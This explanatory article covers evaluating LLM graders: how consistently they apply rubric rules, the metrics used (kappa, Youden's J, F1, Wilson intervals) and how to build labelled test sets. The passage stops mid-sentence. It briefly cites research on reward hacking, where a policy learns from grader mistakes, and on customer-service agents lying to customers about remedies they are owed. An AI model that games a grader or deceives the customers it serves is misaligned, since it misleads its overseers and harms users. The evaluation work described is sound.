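# Measuring how consistently an LLM grader applies a written rule

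## What is an LLM grader, and what does it mean to apply a rule consistently?

An LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that reads a text and a written rule and judges whether the text satisfies the rule. It usually returns pass or fail, although some graders return a score. LLM graders are also commonly called "verifiers" or "judges". Developers use them to measure how good a model's answers are and to produce the reward from which a model learns during training. In both cases, the grader replaces a person who would otherwise read every answer. Whether the grader can do this well depends on how closely its verdicts follow the rule and how much they vary when nothing relevant has changed.

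### What a grader receives and returns

A grader receives a rule, a user's question, and the reply it must assess. The rule is often a rubric, a list of criteria that each state one checkable requirement and often carry a weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical grading prompt for medical and scientific questions. The grader must give an explanation and a true-or-false value for every criterion, and the prompt settles some points on which careful readers could differ. A criterion with several parts is true only if all the parts hold, but if a criterion introduces examples with "such as" or "including", the reply need not contain every example. If a criterion describes a fault, such as being too wordy, "true" means that the fault is present, so a good reply gets "false".

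A medical rubric might contain the rule "The reply must state the maximum daily dose as a number with a unit." Suppose a user asks how much famotidine, an over-the-counter heartburn medicine, an adult can take in a day. Here are three possible replies.

- A clear pass: "Take no more than 40 mg in a day."
- A clear fail: "Follow the directions on the pack, and ask a pharmacist if the heartburn continues."
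- A borderline reply: "Each tablet contains 20 mg of famotidine. Take one when symptoms start, and no more than two tablets a day."

The borderline reply could arguably pass or fail. "Two" is a number, "tablets" is arguably a unit, and anyone can multiply two by 20 mg. But the reply never states the figure of 40 mg, and a reader who has tablets of another strength at home could take the wrong amount. Someone has to decide which verdict is correct before anyone can call a grader right or wrong. Suppose the people who label the examples discuss it and choose fail, because a dose is an amount of the drug and the reader has to calculate that amount. "Fail" is then the reference label, the verdict that evaluators treat as correct. A grader that passes the reply makes an error that Mahmoud and colleagues call "inferred content", which means the grader filled in a required statement from context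 when the reply never made it. This error accounted for 17.9% of the 53,447 wrong passes they sorted by type.

A short program costs less to run than a language model and is enough for many tasks. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service that the company is phasing out, describes string checks that return 1 when an output matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. It recommends a language model for open-ended answers that code handles badly. For example, a program that checks the dose rule by searching for a number followed by "mg" passes the borderline reply, because it finds the strength of one tablet, but fails a reply that says "forty milligrams". A programmer can patch each case, but users and models will keep producing phrasings that the patches miss.

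Rubrics used in training contain criteria much like this one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a patient with severe metabolic acidosis. One criterion, with a weight of 5, requires the reply to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Another, about interpreting a laboratory value, has a weight of 2.

### From verdict to reward

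A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the pick. A low temperature favours the most probable token more heavily, and temperature zero requests that token every time, which is called greedy decoding. A grader's verdict is itself one or a few tokens. If the model gives "pass" a probability of 80% and "fail" 20%, and the software samples from those probabilities unchanged, about one run in five will return "fail" on the same input. When the grader writes an explanation first, the explanation can also differ between runs, and the model then generates its verdict from different text.

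Reinforcement learning uses a grader's verdicts to train a model. The model, called the policy, writes several replies to the same prompt. Each reply receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make better-rewarded replies more likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt, had GPT-4o-mini grade them, and updated the policy with an algorithm that compares each reply's reward with those of the others in its group. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the process as reinforcing whichever strategies bring a higher reward. The procedure does not distinguish a reward that a reply earned by satisfying the rule from one that it received because the grader made a mistake.

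To get one reward out of many verdicts, Mahmoud and colleagues use a weighted share. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Desired properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The first sum adds the weights of the desired properties that the grader finds, and the second adds the weights of the faults that it doesn't find. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards from long and short rubrics are comparable. Gunjal and colleagues use a simpler version, $\sum w_k g_k / \sum w_k$, and word their faults positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), which is equivalent. They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating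 from 1 to 10. The model then has to weigh the criteria itself, and nobody can trace the reward to individual verdicts.

Suppose the dose rule has weight 5. A second criterion, with weight 3, requires advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist. A third, with weight −2, penalizes advice to double up after a missed dose. The borderline reply contains neither piece of advice. If the grader correctly fails it on the dose rule, its reward is (0 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.2. If the grader wrongly passes it, its reward is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7, the same as for the clear pass, so the difference between the two replies no longer trains the policy to state the figure.

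### Four meanings of "consistent"

People who ask whether a grader is consistent may have quite different tests in mind. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, argues that reliability "is not a single property" and divides it into random instability, systematic bias, sensitivity to the prompt and temperature, and disagreement between graders. For a written rule, it is also essential to check whether the verdicts are correct, which this list omits. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, write a grader as a function $J(x, c)$ of a text $x$ and a criterion $c$, and the correct verdict as $y^*(x, c)$. With small additions, this notation covers four separate comparisons.

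| Property | What the test compares | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | The grader's verdict and the reference label | $J(x,c) = y^*(x,c)$ |
| Repeatability | Two runs of one grader on identical input | $J_{\text{run 1}}(x,c) = J_{\text{run 2}}(x,c)$ |
| Stability under rewording | Verdicts under the rule and under a paraphrase $c'$ | $J(x,c) = J(x,c')$ |
| Agreement between graders | Verdicts of two different models, $J$ and $K$ | $J(x,c) = K(x,c)$ |

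Agreement with the labels is the only one of the four that requires a correct answer. It also takes the most work, because people have to read the examples and resolve cases like the two tablets. The accuracy of the test is limited by how good their decisions are.

NIST, the US standards institute, defines repeatability as the closeness of successive measurements of the same quantity under the same conditions. For a grader, the same conditions mean the same model and settings, and identical text for the rule, question and reply. If the borderline reply fails on Monday and passes on Tuesday under these conditions, the grader has a repeatability problem, whichever verdict is right.

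Rewording a rule can change its meaning, so a test of rewording needs someone to confirm that the reference labels are still correct under the new wording. For example, the dose rule could be paraphrased as "The reply must give the largest amount a person may take per day, as a figure with a unit." "Two tablets" is more plausibly an amount than a dose, so a grader that fails it under the original rule and passes it under the paraphrase may have read both correctly. Results can shift even when the paraphrase is meant to be equivalent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had a panel of graders score student essays under an original and a paraphrased rubric, then ranked the graders from harshest to most lenient under each. The two rankings correlated (1 would mean an identical order) at 0.89 for essays in Portuguese and only 0.56 for essays in English.

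A second model costs far less than a panel of experts, but the evidence is against using agreement between graders as a substitute for expert labels. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared pairs of research ideas and gave the same answer 82% of the time. Each matched the human answer only 64–65% of the time, and the people matched one another in 44% of cases. Many of the mismatches between models and people involved ties, so outright opposition was rare. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern for legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, three LLM graders agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each grader correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). Some of that weakness is probably due to noise in the labels, since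 the annotators agreed so little. Still, agreement alone can't show whether two models both understand the rule or just share a habit.

The way agreement between graders is measured also matters. Sunkavalli's twelve graders tracked human essay scores about equally well, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the level of their scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Graders that rank essays similarly can therefore pass very different numbers of them at the same pass mark.

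### Repeating a wrong verdict

Suppose a grader runs 100 times on the borderline reply, and each time it multiplies two tablets by 20 mg, gets 40 mg and returns "pass". Its repeatability on that reply is perfect, but all 100 verdicts are wrong when compared with the reference label. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* compares such an error to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Finding the error requires a second source of truth, because further readings will only repeat it.

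A grader can be consistent without applying the rule correctly. For example, a grader that returns "pass" for every reply gives the same verdict every time it is run, however the rule is paraphrased, and agrees completely with any other grader built the same way. But it matches only one of the three labels on the famotidine replies.

Real graders show milder forms of this. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models score 300 replies from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the results with the average of nine human scores. LLaMA-3-8B gave an identical score in all three runs for 97.3% of replies and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. The nine people correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among them cannot explain the models' low correlations. The experiment shows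 that a grader can give the same scores repeatedly and still agree only weakly with human scores. Both models are weak by 2026 standards, though, so their error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of current graders.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a comparable split in graders that pick the better of two replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeatability. But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the share of wins for one position differed from 50% by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points, respectively. They point out that a grader that always chose the reply in position A would be perfectly repeatable while ignoring the content.

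Chen and colleagues therefore add a second requirement to stability. The verdict should change when an edit to the text changes the correct answer, and stay the same when it doesn't. "In a day, take 40 mg at most" should still pass the dose rule, but "In a day, 40 mg is usually enough" should fail because it no longer states a maximum. They tested seven graders on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct answer. Verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the edits that didn't change the correct answer, but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that did.

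Poor repeatability limits how often a grader can be correct. If a grader passes the borderline reply in 70 of 100 runs, it is right 30 times under the label "fail", and it would have been right only 70 times if the labellers had chosen "pass". A perfectly repeatable grader would be right in all 100 runs or in none, depending on whether its verdict matched the label.

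## Which labelled examples test a grader's use of a rule?

A test against reference labels depends as much on which texts are chosen as on how carefully they are labelled. A grader can do well on a hundred clear passes and fails and still get a borderline case like the two-tablet reply wrong every time.

### Building the test set

The first step is to make the rule specific, because people can't label texts consistently if each of them fills the gaps in the rule differently. For *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had experts write 4,014 pass-or-fail criteria for reports by AI research agents. The experts specified entities, units, dates and tolerances so that a grader could decide each criterion without searching the web. The dose rule would similarly need to specify whether "forty milligrams" counts as a number and whether a range such as "20 to 40 mg" is acceptable.

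Most of the texts should come from the model that the grader will assess, in response to the kinds of question that model will receive. If the grader will supply a reward, that model is the policy being trained, and its replies change during training, so the set can go out of date. An ordinary sample consists mainly of easy cases, so evaluators add replies close to the rule's boundary. If the rule requires a reply to state the maximum daily dose, for example, one added reply might give only the maximum single dose, and another might give the right daily figure without presenting it as a limit. It helps to report results on these added replies separately, because the ordinary sample estimates how often the grader will err in use, whereas a combined figure depends on how many hard cases the evaluators added.

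Pairs of replies that differ only in the feature the rule names are especially useful. "Take no more than 40 mg in a day" passes the dose rule, and "Take no more than 40 in a day" fails because it has no unit. A grader that passes both is not checking for the unit, but the first reply alone would not reveal this. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole cases. It tests whether customer-service agents lie to customers about refunds and other remedies the company owes them. The researchers varied the facts that decide eligibility under written policies, producing 64 cases where the company owes the customer the remedy and 48 where a refusal is correct. A grader that treats every refusal as a lie will get the second group wrong.

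At least two people then label every text without seeing each other's labels or the grader's verdicts. Wang and colleagues took one report for each of 20 tasks and had two or three experts independently label it on its criteria, 402 in total. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.715 between pairs of experts. Although the criteria were written to be precise, the experts disagreed on 65 of them, about one in six, and settled all of these through discussion. The 402 labels carry less information than labels on 402 separate texts would, because a grader that misreads one report can get several of its criteria wrong.

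Evaluators set aside half of the texts before anyone tunes the grading prompt. Otherwise, they could reword the prompt until it fitted these particular labels, and the agreement rate would overstate how well the grader does on new texts. Both replies in a near-identical pair belong in the same half, because tuning the prompt on one gives the grader an unfair advantage on the other. If evaluators change the rule or the prompt after looking at the results on the held-out half, that half becomes development data and they need new held-out texts.

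### What disagreement between labellers means

Some disagreements between labellers come from carelessness. A labeller who overlooked the second sentence of a reply will usually withdraw the label once a colleague points out that sentence. Other disagreements persist after both labellers have read the same text closely. The two-tablet reply is an example, because the original rule leaves unclear whether a number of tablets counts as a dose.

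Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition indeterminacy and trace it to two causes. The first is ambiguity, where context is missing. If labellers see the reply "Yes, but no more than that in a day" but not the user's question, they don't know what "that" refers to. More context fixes this problem. The second cause is vagueness, which a better definition fixes. Here the rule uses a concept without defining it fully, such as "dose" in the example or "stereotype", which *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* mentions.

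Usually the best response is to amend the rule. The labellers who failed the two-tablet reply could add "in milligrams; a number of tablets does not count", and then relabel every text the change affects. The grader needs the new wording too, because otherwise evaluators are testing it on a decision that only the labellers know about. Some odd cases don't justify another clause. Evaluators can mark these as indeterminate, leave them out of the agreement rate and report how many there were.

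If labellers have to choose pass or fail, these cases are hard to find afterwards. Let $\theta_P$ be the share of labellers who think only "pass" is reasonable, $\theta_F$ the share who think only "fail" is, and $\theta_{PF}$ the share who would accept either. If people in the last group choose "pass" with probability $f$, the share of "pass" labels is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \theta_P + f\,\theta_{PF}$$

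If 40% of the labels on a reply are "pass", it may be that 40% of people firmly believe it passes and 60% firmly believe it fails. The same figure also results if 10% accept only "pass", 30% accept only "fail", and the other 60% accept either and split evenly, since 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under this model of how people choose, the underlying views can be recovered from the labels only if the options cover every combination of verdicts a person might accept. For a pass-or-fail rule, that means adding a "maybe" option with an instruction to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable.

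The method of scoring agreement can change which grader looks best. The researchers compared eight commercial models as graders on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh when they scored agreement with forced choices. When they instead compared all the labels that people and graders would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

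However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to estimate which other labels people would have accepted, and the size of the reversal depends on the assumptions they used. The explanation for the reversal has firmer support, because the researchers could ask the graders for both a forced choice and all the labels they would accept. For the fluency of summaries, the estimated chance that a grader would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 10% to 53%. Two graders can therefore accept the same labels for a borderline text and still return different verdicts.

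For rules that nobody can specify completely, Guerdan and colleagues recommend that labellers mark every verdict they consider reasonable, though this takes more effort per text. If forced-choice labels already exist, evaluators can collect both kinds of label for a small subset. In the experiments, 100 such items worked almost as well as complete data. If only forced choices are available, the researchers suggest comparing how the labels are spread between the options, since a majority label discards the minority view. The developer can then decide how to treat texts with more than one reasonable verdict. A filter for harmful text might reject all of them, and a developer worried about overdoses might fail every doubtful reply about a medicine.

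### A qualification test with 60 dialogues

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* required its grader to pass a test of this kind. The grader reads a dialogue between an agent and a customer, along with the facts of the case, and decides whether the agent lied. Two annotators independently labelled 60 items without seeing any grader's output, then resolved their disagreements. Thirty of the items were used to develop the prompt. The other 30 came from combinations of incentive and customer trust that were not in the first set, and the annotators labelled them only after the prompt was final.

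Each of five candidate graders ran three times on each set. Two met the qualifying standard, a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on both sets.

| Grader | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | False positives, as the researchers define them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.799 | 0.831 | 9.3% | Qualified |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.841 | 0.923 | 2.4% | Qualified |
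| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.638 | 1.000 | 2.6% | Rejected |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.601 | 0.974 | 0.0% | Rejected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.581 | 0.858 | 11.0% | Rejected |

In this test, a "false positive" is a wrong accusation, and the false-positive rate is the share of the grader's lie verdicts that the human consensus rejected. For a grader applying a rule such as "the agent must not lie", the term would usually mean the share of lying dialogues that the grader passes. The two rates can differ widely. DeepSeek Chat accused no honest agent, but its verdicts matched the labels only 89.4% of the time, which is 19 errors in 180 verdicts. All 19 must have been missed lies, and each would have been a wrong pass in training. The 15% limit does not restrict such errors, so the kappa threshold has to limit them.

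Thirty dialogues can establish very little about a grader. A grader that is wrong about 10% of dialogues would still get all 30 right about 4% of the time. The limit on wrong accusations is measured on even fewer dialogues, because it counts only lie verdicts. If a grader returns ten of them, one mistake gives an error rate of 10% and two give 20%, so a single dialogue can decide whether the grader meets the limit. Running the grader three times does not help much, because the 90 verdicts cover the same 30 dialogues.

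Every candidate did better on the held-out set than on the set used to develop the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.638 to perfect agreement, and all three rejected graders cleared the kappa threshold on the held-out set. Overfitting would produce the opposite pattern, so the development items were probably harder.

The researchers later had the other four candidates regrade a larger collection of dialogues and compared the results with GPT-5.1's. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had qualified, gave lie rates that differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average, partly because some of its outputs were malformed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not qualified, differed by only 3.4 points. But GPT-5.4-mini, which also had not qualified, differed by 27 points on how often customers detected a lie. A test of this size may identify a grader with serious problems, but it can't reliably show which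 of two reasonable graders is better.

### Testing whether a grader can replace a human reviewer

In some fields, experts don't agree on one correct answer. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German law, cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 people marked the same 15 exam answers. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. *BenGER*'s own reviewers, who marked blind, differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100 on the same solution. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues therefore tested whether a grader could stand in for a randomly drawn reviewer.

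Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed this test for situations without settled reference labels. The evaluator leaves out one reviewer $j$ and checks, for each text, whether the grader or that reviewer comes closer to the remaining reviewers. Let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of texts on which the grader is at least as close, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the reviewer is. The grader wins against reviewer $j$ if the data show, with statistical significance, that

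$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an allowance in the grader's favour, because a grader costs less than a person. The evaluator repeats this for every reviewer and corrects for the number of comparisons. The winning rate is the share of reviewers the grader wins against, and the grader passes if that rate is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 texts.

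Nagl and colleagues had five blind reviewers, with three marking each solution, and set $\varepsilon$ at 0.15. They also ran a version with a single expert, who had created the task. In that version, the test compares how close the grader and the reviewers come to the expert's mark, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.20. GPT-5.4-mini got the same result in both versions. Its winning rate was 0.60 on human-written answers, which is a pass, and 0.00 on answers written by language models. Five other graders took the test with the blind reviewers, and none passed on the model-written answers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest winning rate of the five on those answers, at 0.20.

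These figures come from 30 human-written and 15 model-written answers. Nagl and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate, and they describe the pass as a promising direction. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the model-written answers, so even a good grader would have struggled to reach significance. GPT-5.4-mini came closer than one reviewer on six of nine answers, but this did not count as a win. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had the same difficulty with 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, and it set the winning rate aside as uninformative.

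Still, small samples probably don't explain the whole drop, because measures that don't depend on significance fell too. Averaged over the blind reviewers, the share of answers on which GPT-5.4-mini was at least as close as the reviewer fell from 0.62 to 0.41, and its correlation with the average human mark fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Against one reviewer, it came closer on 13 of 19 human-written answers but only 1 of 11 model-written ones. However, half of the "human-written" answers came from people who were allowed to use AI, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate human writing from model writing.

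Passing this test is also a weaker result than matching labels that people have discussed and settled. When reviewers differ by 24 points, a grader can be far from any defensible mark and still be as close to the group as a typical member. If the reviewers share a misreading of the rule, a grader with the same misreading will do well. But the difference between human-written and model-written answers matters for any labelled set. A developer who had tested GPT-5.4-mini only on the human-written answers would have seen it pass, and might then have used it to grade a model's answers, where it did worse.

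## How is agreement between a grader and the labels calculated?

Once a grader has run on a labelled set, every text falls into one of four groups: right passes, wrong passes, right fails and wrong fails. The usual measures are calculated from the counts in these groups, but they can give very different impressions of the same grader, especially when most texts satisfy the rule.

### Counting the errors

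Suppose a grader applies the dose rule to 200 replies, of which 160 satisfy the rule and 40 break it.

| | Label: pass | Label: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 152 (TP) | 10 (FP) | 162 |
| Grader: fail | 8 (FN) | 30 (TN) | 38 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The abbreviations stand for true and false positives and negatives, where "positive" means "pass". Three rates follow directly.

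$$\text{agreement rate} = \frac{TP+TN}{N} = \frac{182}{200} = 91\%$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

$$\text{false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{FN+TP} = \frac{8}{160} = 5\%$$

The grader passes one in four of the replies that break the rule. Those replies make up a fifth of the set, so the ten wrong passes lower the agreement rate by only 5 percentage points.

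Many papers instead use two terms from medical testing, sensitivity (one minus the false-negative rate) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). Papers about harmful content often swap the classes so that "positive" means a violation, as the customer-service study described earlier did.

### F1, Cohen's kappa and Youden's J

F1 combines precision, the share of the grader's passes that are right (152 of 162), with recall, the share of compliant replies that the grader passes (152 of 160).

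$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} = \frac{304}{322} \approx 0.94$$

Right fails don't appear in the formula, so the result depends on which class counts as positive. If "fail" is the positive class, the same grader has an F1 of 60/78, or 0.77. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the positive class.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance if the verdicts and labels were unrelated. The grader passes 81% of the replies, and 80% of the replies are labeled "pass". By chance, the verdict and label would both be "pass" on 0.81 × 0.80 = 64.8% of replies and both "fail" on 0.19 × 0.20 = 3.8%, so $p_e$ is 68.6%.

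$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.91-0.686}{1-0.686} \approx 0.71$$

Youden's J subtracts both error rates from one.

$$J = 1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR} = 1-0.25-0.05 = 0.70$$

J also equals the grader's pass rate on compliant replies (95%) minus its pass rate on rule-breaking ones (25%). Some papers report balanced accuracy, which is $(J+1)/2$, or 0.85 here. The two measures always rank graders in the same order.

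A grader that passes all 200 replies scores 80% agreement and an F1 of 0.89 without applying the rule at all. Its kappa and J are both zero, which is why those two measures are useful.

### Why the share of compliant texts matters

Suppose the grader keeps the same error rates, 25% and 5%, but runs on sets with different shares of compliant replies.

| Compliant share | Agreement rate | F1 ("pass" positive) | Kappa | J |
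|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 79% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 85% | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 91% | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 94% | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.70 |

Agreement rises with the compliant share because this grader does better on compliant replies. Kappa rises and then falls. At 95% compliant, verdicts unrelated to the labels would agree with them 87% of the time, so the few remaining errors take up a large part of the other 13 points. J stays the same because each error rate uses replies from only one class. This holds only if the replies within each class are equally hard. Adding borderline replies such as the two-tablet one would lower J too.

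Real results show the same effect on kappa. In *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of how language models convey political information, three graders were unanimous on 93.0% of the verdicts under one rubric and 92.5% under another. Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.29 for the first and 0.89 for the second. The difference comes from the pass rates, which were 96.6% and 35.9%. Gwet's AC1, an alternative coefficient whose baseline shrinks as one verdict comes to dominate, gives 0.95 for the first rubric. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 isn't interchangeable with kappa because it estimates something different.

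The grader a developer picks can depend on the measure used. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 labelled texts, of which 83 were violations. Grader A missed 20 violations and wrongly rejected 133 acceptable texts. Grader B missed 36 and wrongly rejected 69. B scores higher on agreement, at 90% against 85%, and on F1. It also scores higher on kappa, at 0.42 against 0.38 when calculated from these counts. A scores higher on J, at 0.61 against 0.49, because it missed 24% of the violations and B missed 43%.

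Collot and colleagues argue for judging graders by J when the aim is to compare models. If two models truly differ by $\Delta x$ in how often they satisfy a rule, and the grader has the same error rates for both, the measured difference will be $J\,\Delta x$ on average. With a J of 0.70, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7 on average, and the gap in average reward between compliant and rule-breaking replies during training is reduced by the same factor. In their simulation of 100,000 choices among three graders, choosing the one with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking of models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for the agreement rate and 62% for F1.

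J gives the two error rates equal weight. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of rule-breaking replies and wrongly fails 25% of compliant ones also has a J of 0.70, but a developer worried about overdoses would much prefer it to the grader in the example. The two error rates are therefore the most important figures to report, ideally with the four counts, from which readers can calculate everything else. J is useful for ranking graders when both errors matter about equally. The agreement rate is easy to understand, but readers also need the agreement rate of a grader that passes everything, for comparison.

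Collot and colleagues consider kappa the wrong measure for choosing a grader, because correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. Kappa is still suitable for comparing two people's labels, where neither set is the truth, and it can show whether a grader matches the labels as well as people match each other on the same texts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement as well as chance-corrected agreement, because the corrected figures can be low or unstable when most items have the same label.

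Norman and colleagues tested 21 current graders on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies, and found that raw agreement with human preferences exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. Some of the gap may come from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out.

### Recomputing a published table

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations and then grade its own answers against the official ones. They compared these grades with human ratings and reported each cell of the comparison table as a share of all the answers.

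| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers, which the paper calls the "false negative rate". The standard false-negative rate counts only the answers that people rated correct. These were 72.0% of the total, so the rate is 10.8/72.0, or 15.0%. The grader also wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers, and people rated 28.0% incorrect, so the false-positive rate is 0.9/28.0, or 3.2%. These figures give a J of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.74.

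This grader agrees with its labels less often than the one in the dose example (88.3% against 91%), but it has a higher J and wrongly passes a far smaller share of bad answers. Many of its errors came from being too strict. GPT-4o tended to mark down answers that gave more detail than a short official answer. Its kappa of 0.74 is below the 0.88 that Chae and colleagues found between their two human raters.

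Papers calculate error rates with at least three different denominators. The ten wrong passes in the dose example are 5% of all replies, 25% of the rule-breaking replies, and 6% of the grader's passes. The customer-service study used the third kind of rate, reporting wrong accusations as a share of all its grader's accusations. Only the second kind can go into the formula for J, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing error rates across papers.

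### Several raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters and uses each rater's own pass rate to calculate chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa allows more than two raters and pools their pass rates into a single rate $p$. For pass-or-fail verdicts, its chance agreement is $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on a text, averaged over all the texts.

Krippendorff's alpha also works when some raters have skipped some texts, and it can count a small disagreement on a scale as less serious than a large one. It equals $1-D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Han and Kim (2026) used it for five graders in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They measured disagreement by the distance between scores for ratings from 1 to 5, and by whether the verdicts matched for pass-or-fail grading.

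Neither coefficient measures whether the raters are right. In a test on news summaries, Han and Kim rewrote the parts of a rubric that the graders disagreed about most. Alpha among the graders rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) measures correctness with F1 against human labels, and consistency across repeated runs with percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa. F1 was a reasonable choice because the datasets had similar numbers of positive and negative labels. For repeated runs of a single grader, the flip rate is a more direct measure than any of these.

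### How many rule-breaking texts a test needs

The false-positive rate of 25% comes from only 40 replies, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for a rate $\hat p$ observed on $n$ texts, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence.

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 10 wrong passes in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 40%. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails when a grader makes no errors, because its width is then zero. For no wrong passes in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 9%, so a grader with a perfect score on 40 rule-breaking replies could still pass one in twelve such replies.

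More rule-breaking replies narrow the range, but slowly. Halving the width takes about four times as many.

| Rule-breaking replies | 95% interval if 25% pass | Total labels if 20% break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 14% to 40% | 200 |
| 100 | 18% to 34% | 500 |
| 200 | 20% to 31% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 21% to 29% | 2,000 |

The 160 compliant replies already give a fairly narrow range for the false-negative rate, from 3% to 10%. The uncertainty in J (roughly 0.56 to 0.84) therefore comes almost entirely from the 40 rule-breaking replies, and labelling another hundred compliant replies would barely reduce it. If a policy breaks the rule in only 5% of its replies, an ordinary sample would need 4,000 labels to include 200 violations.

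Evaluators can find violations with fewer labels by labeling replies from a source where violations are common, such as an older or weaker model, although the grader may make different errors on those replies. Labeling mostly replies that the grader has failed also finds more violations, but the sample will contain too few wrong passes. This makes the false-positive rate look too low unless the evaluators weight the replies to correct for the selection.

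### Why criteria from one reply are not independent

These intervals assume that the verdicts are independent. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, lists the same requirement for kappa. Verdicts on several criteria for the same reply, as in the 402 research-report labels, aren't independent. They carry less information than the same number of independent verdicts, and the loss can be estimated.

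*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement between a grader and human labels on 664 criteria, which came from just 100 replies. A standard approximation for the effective number of verdicts is

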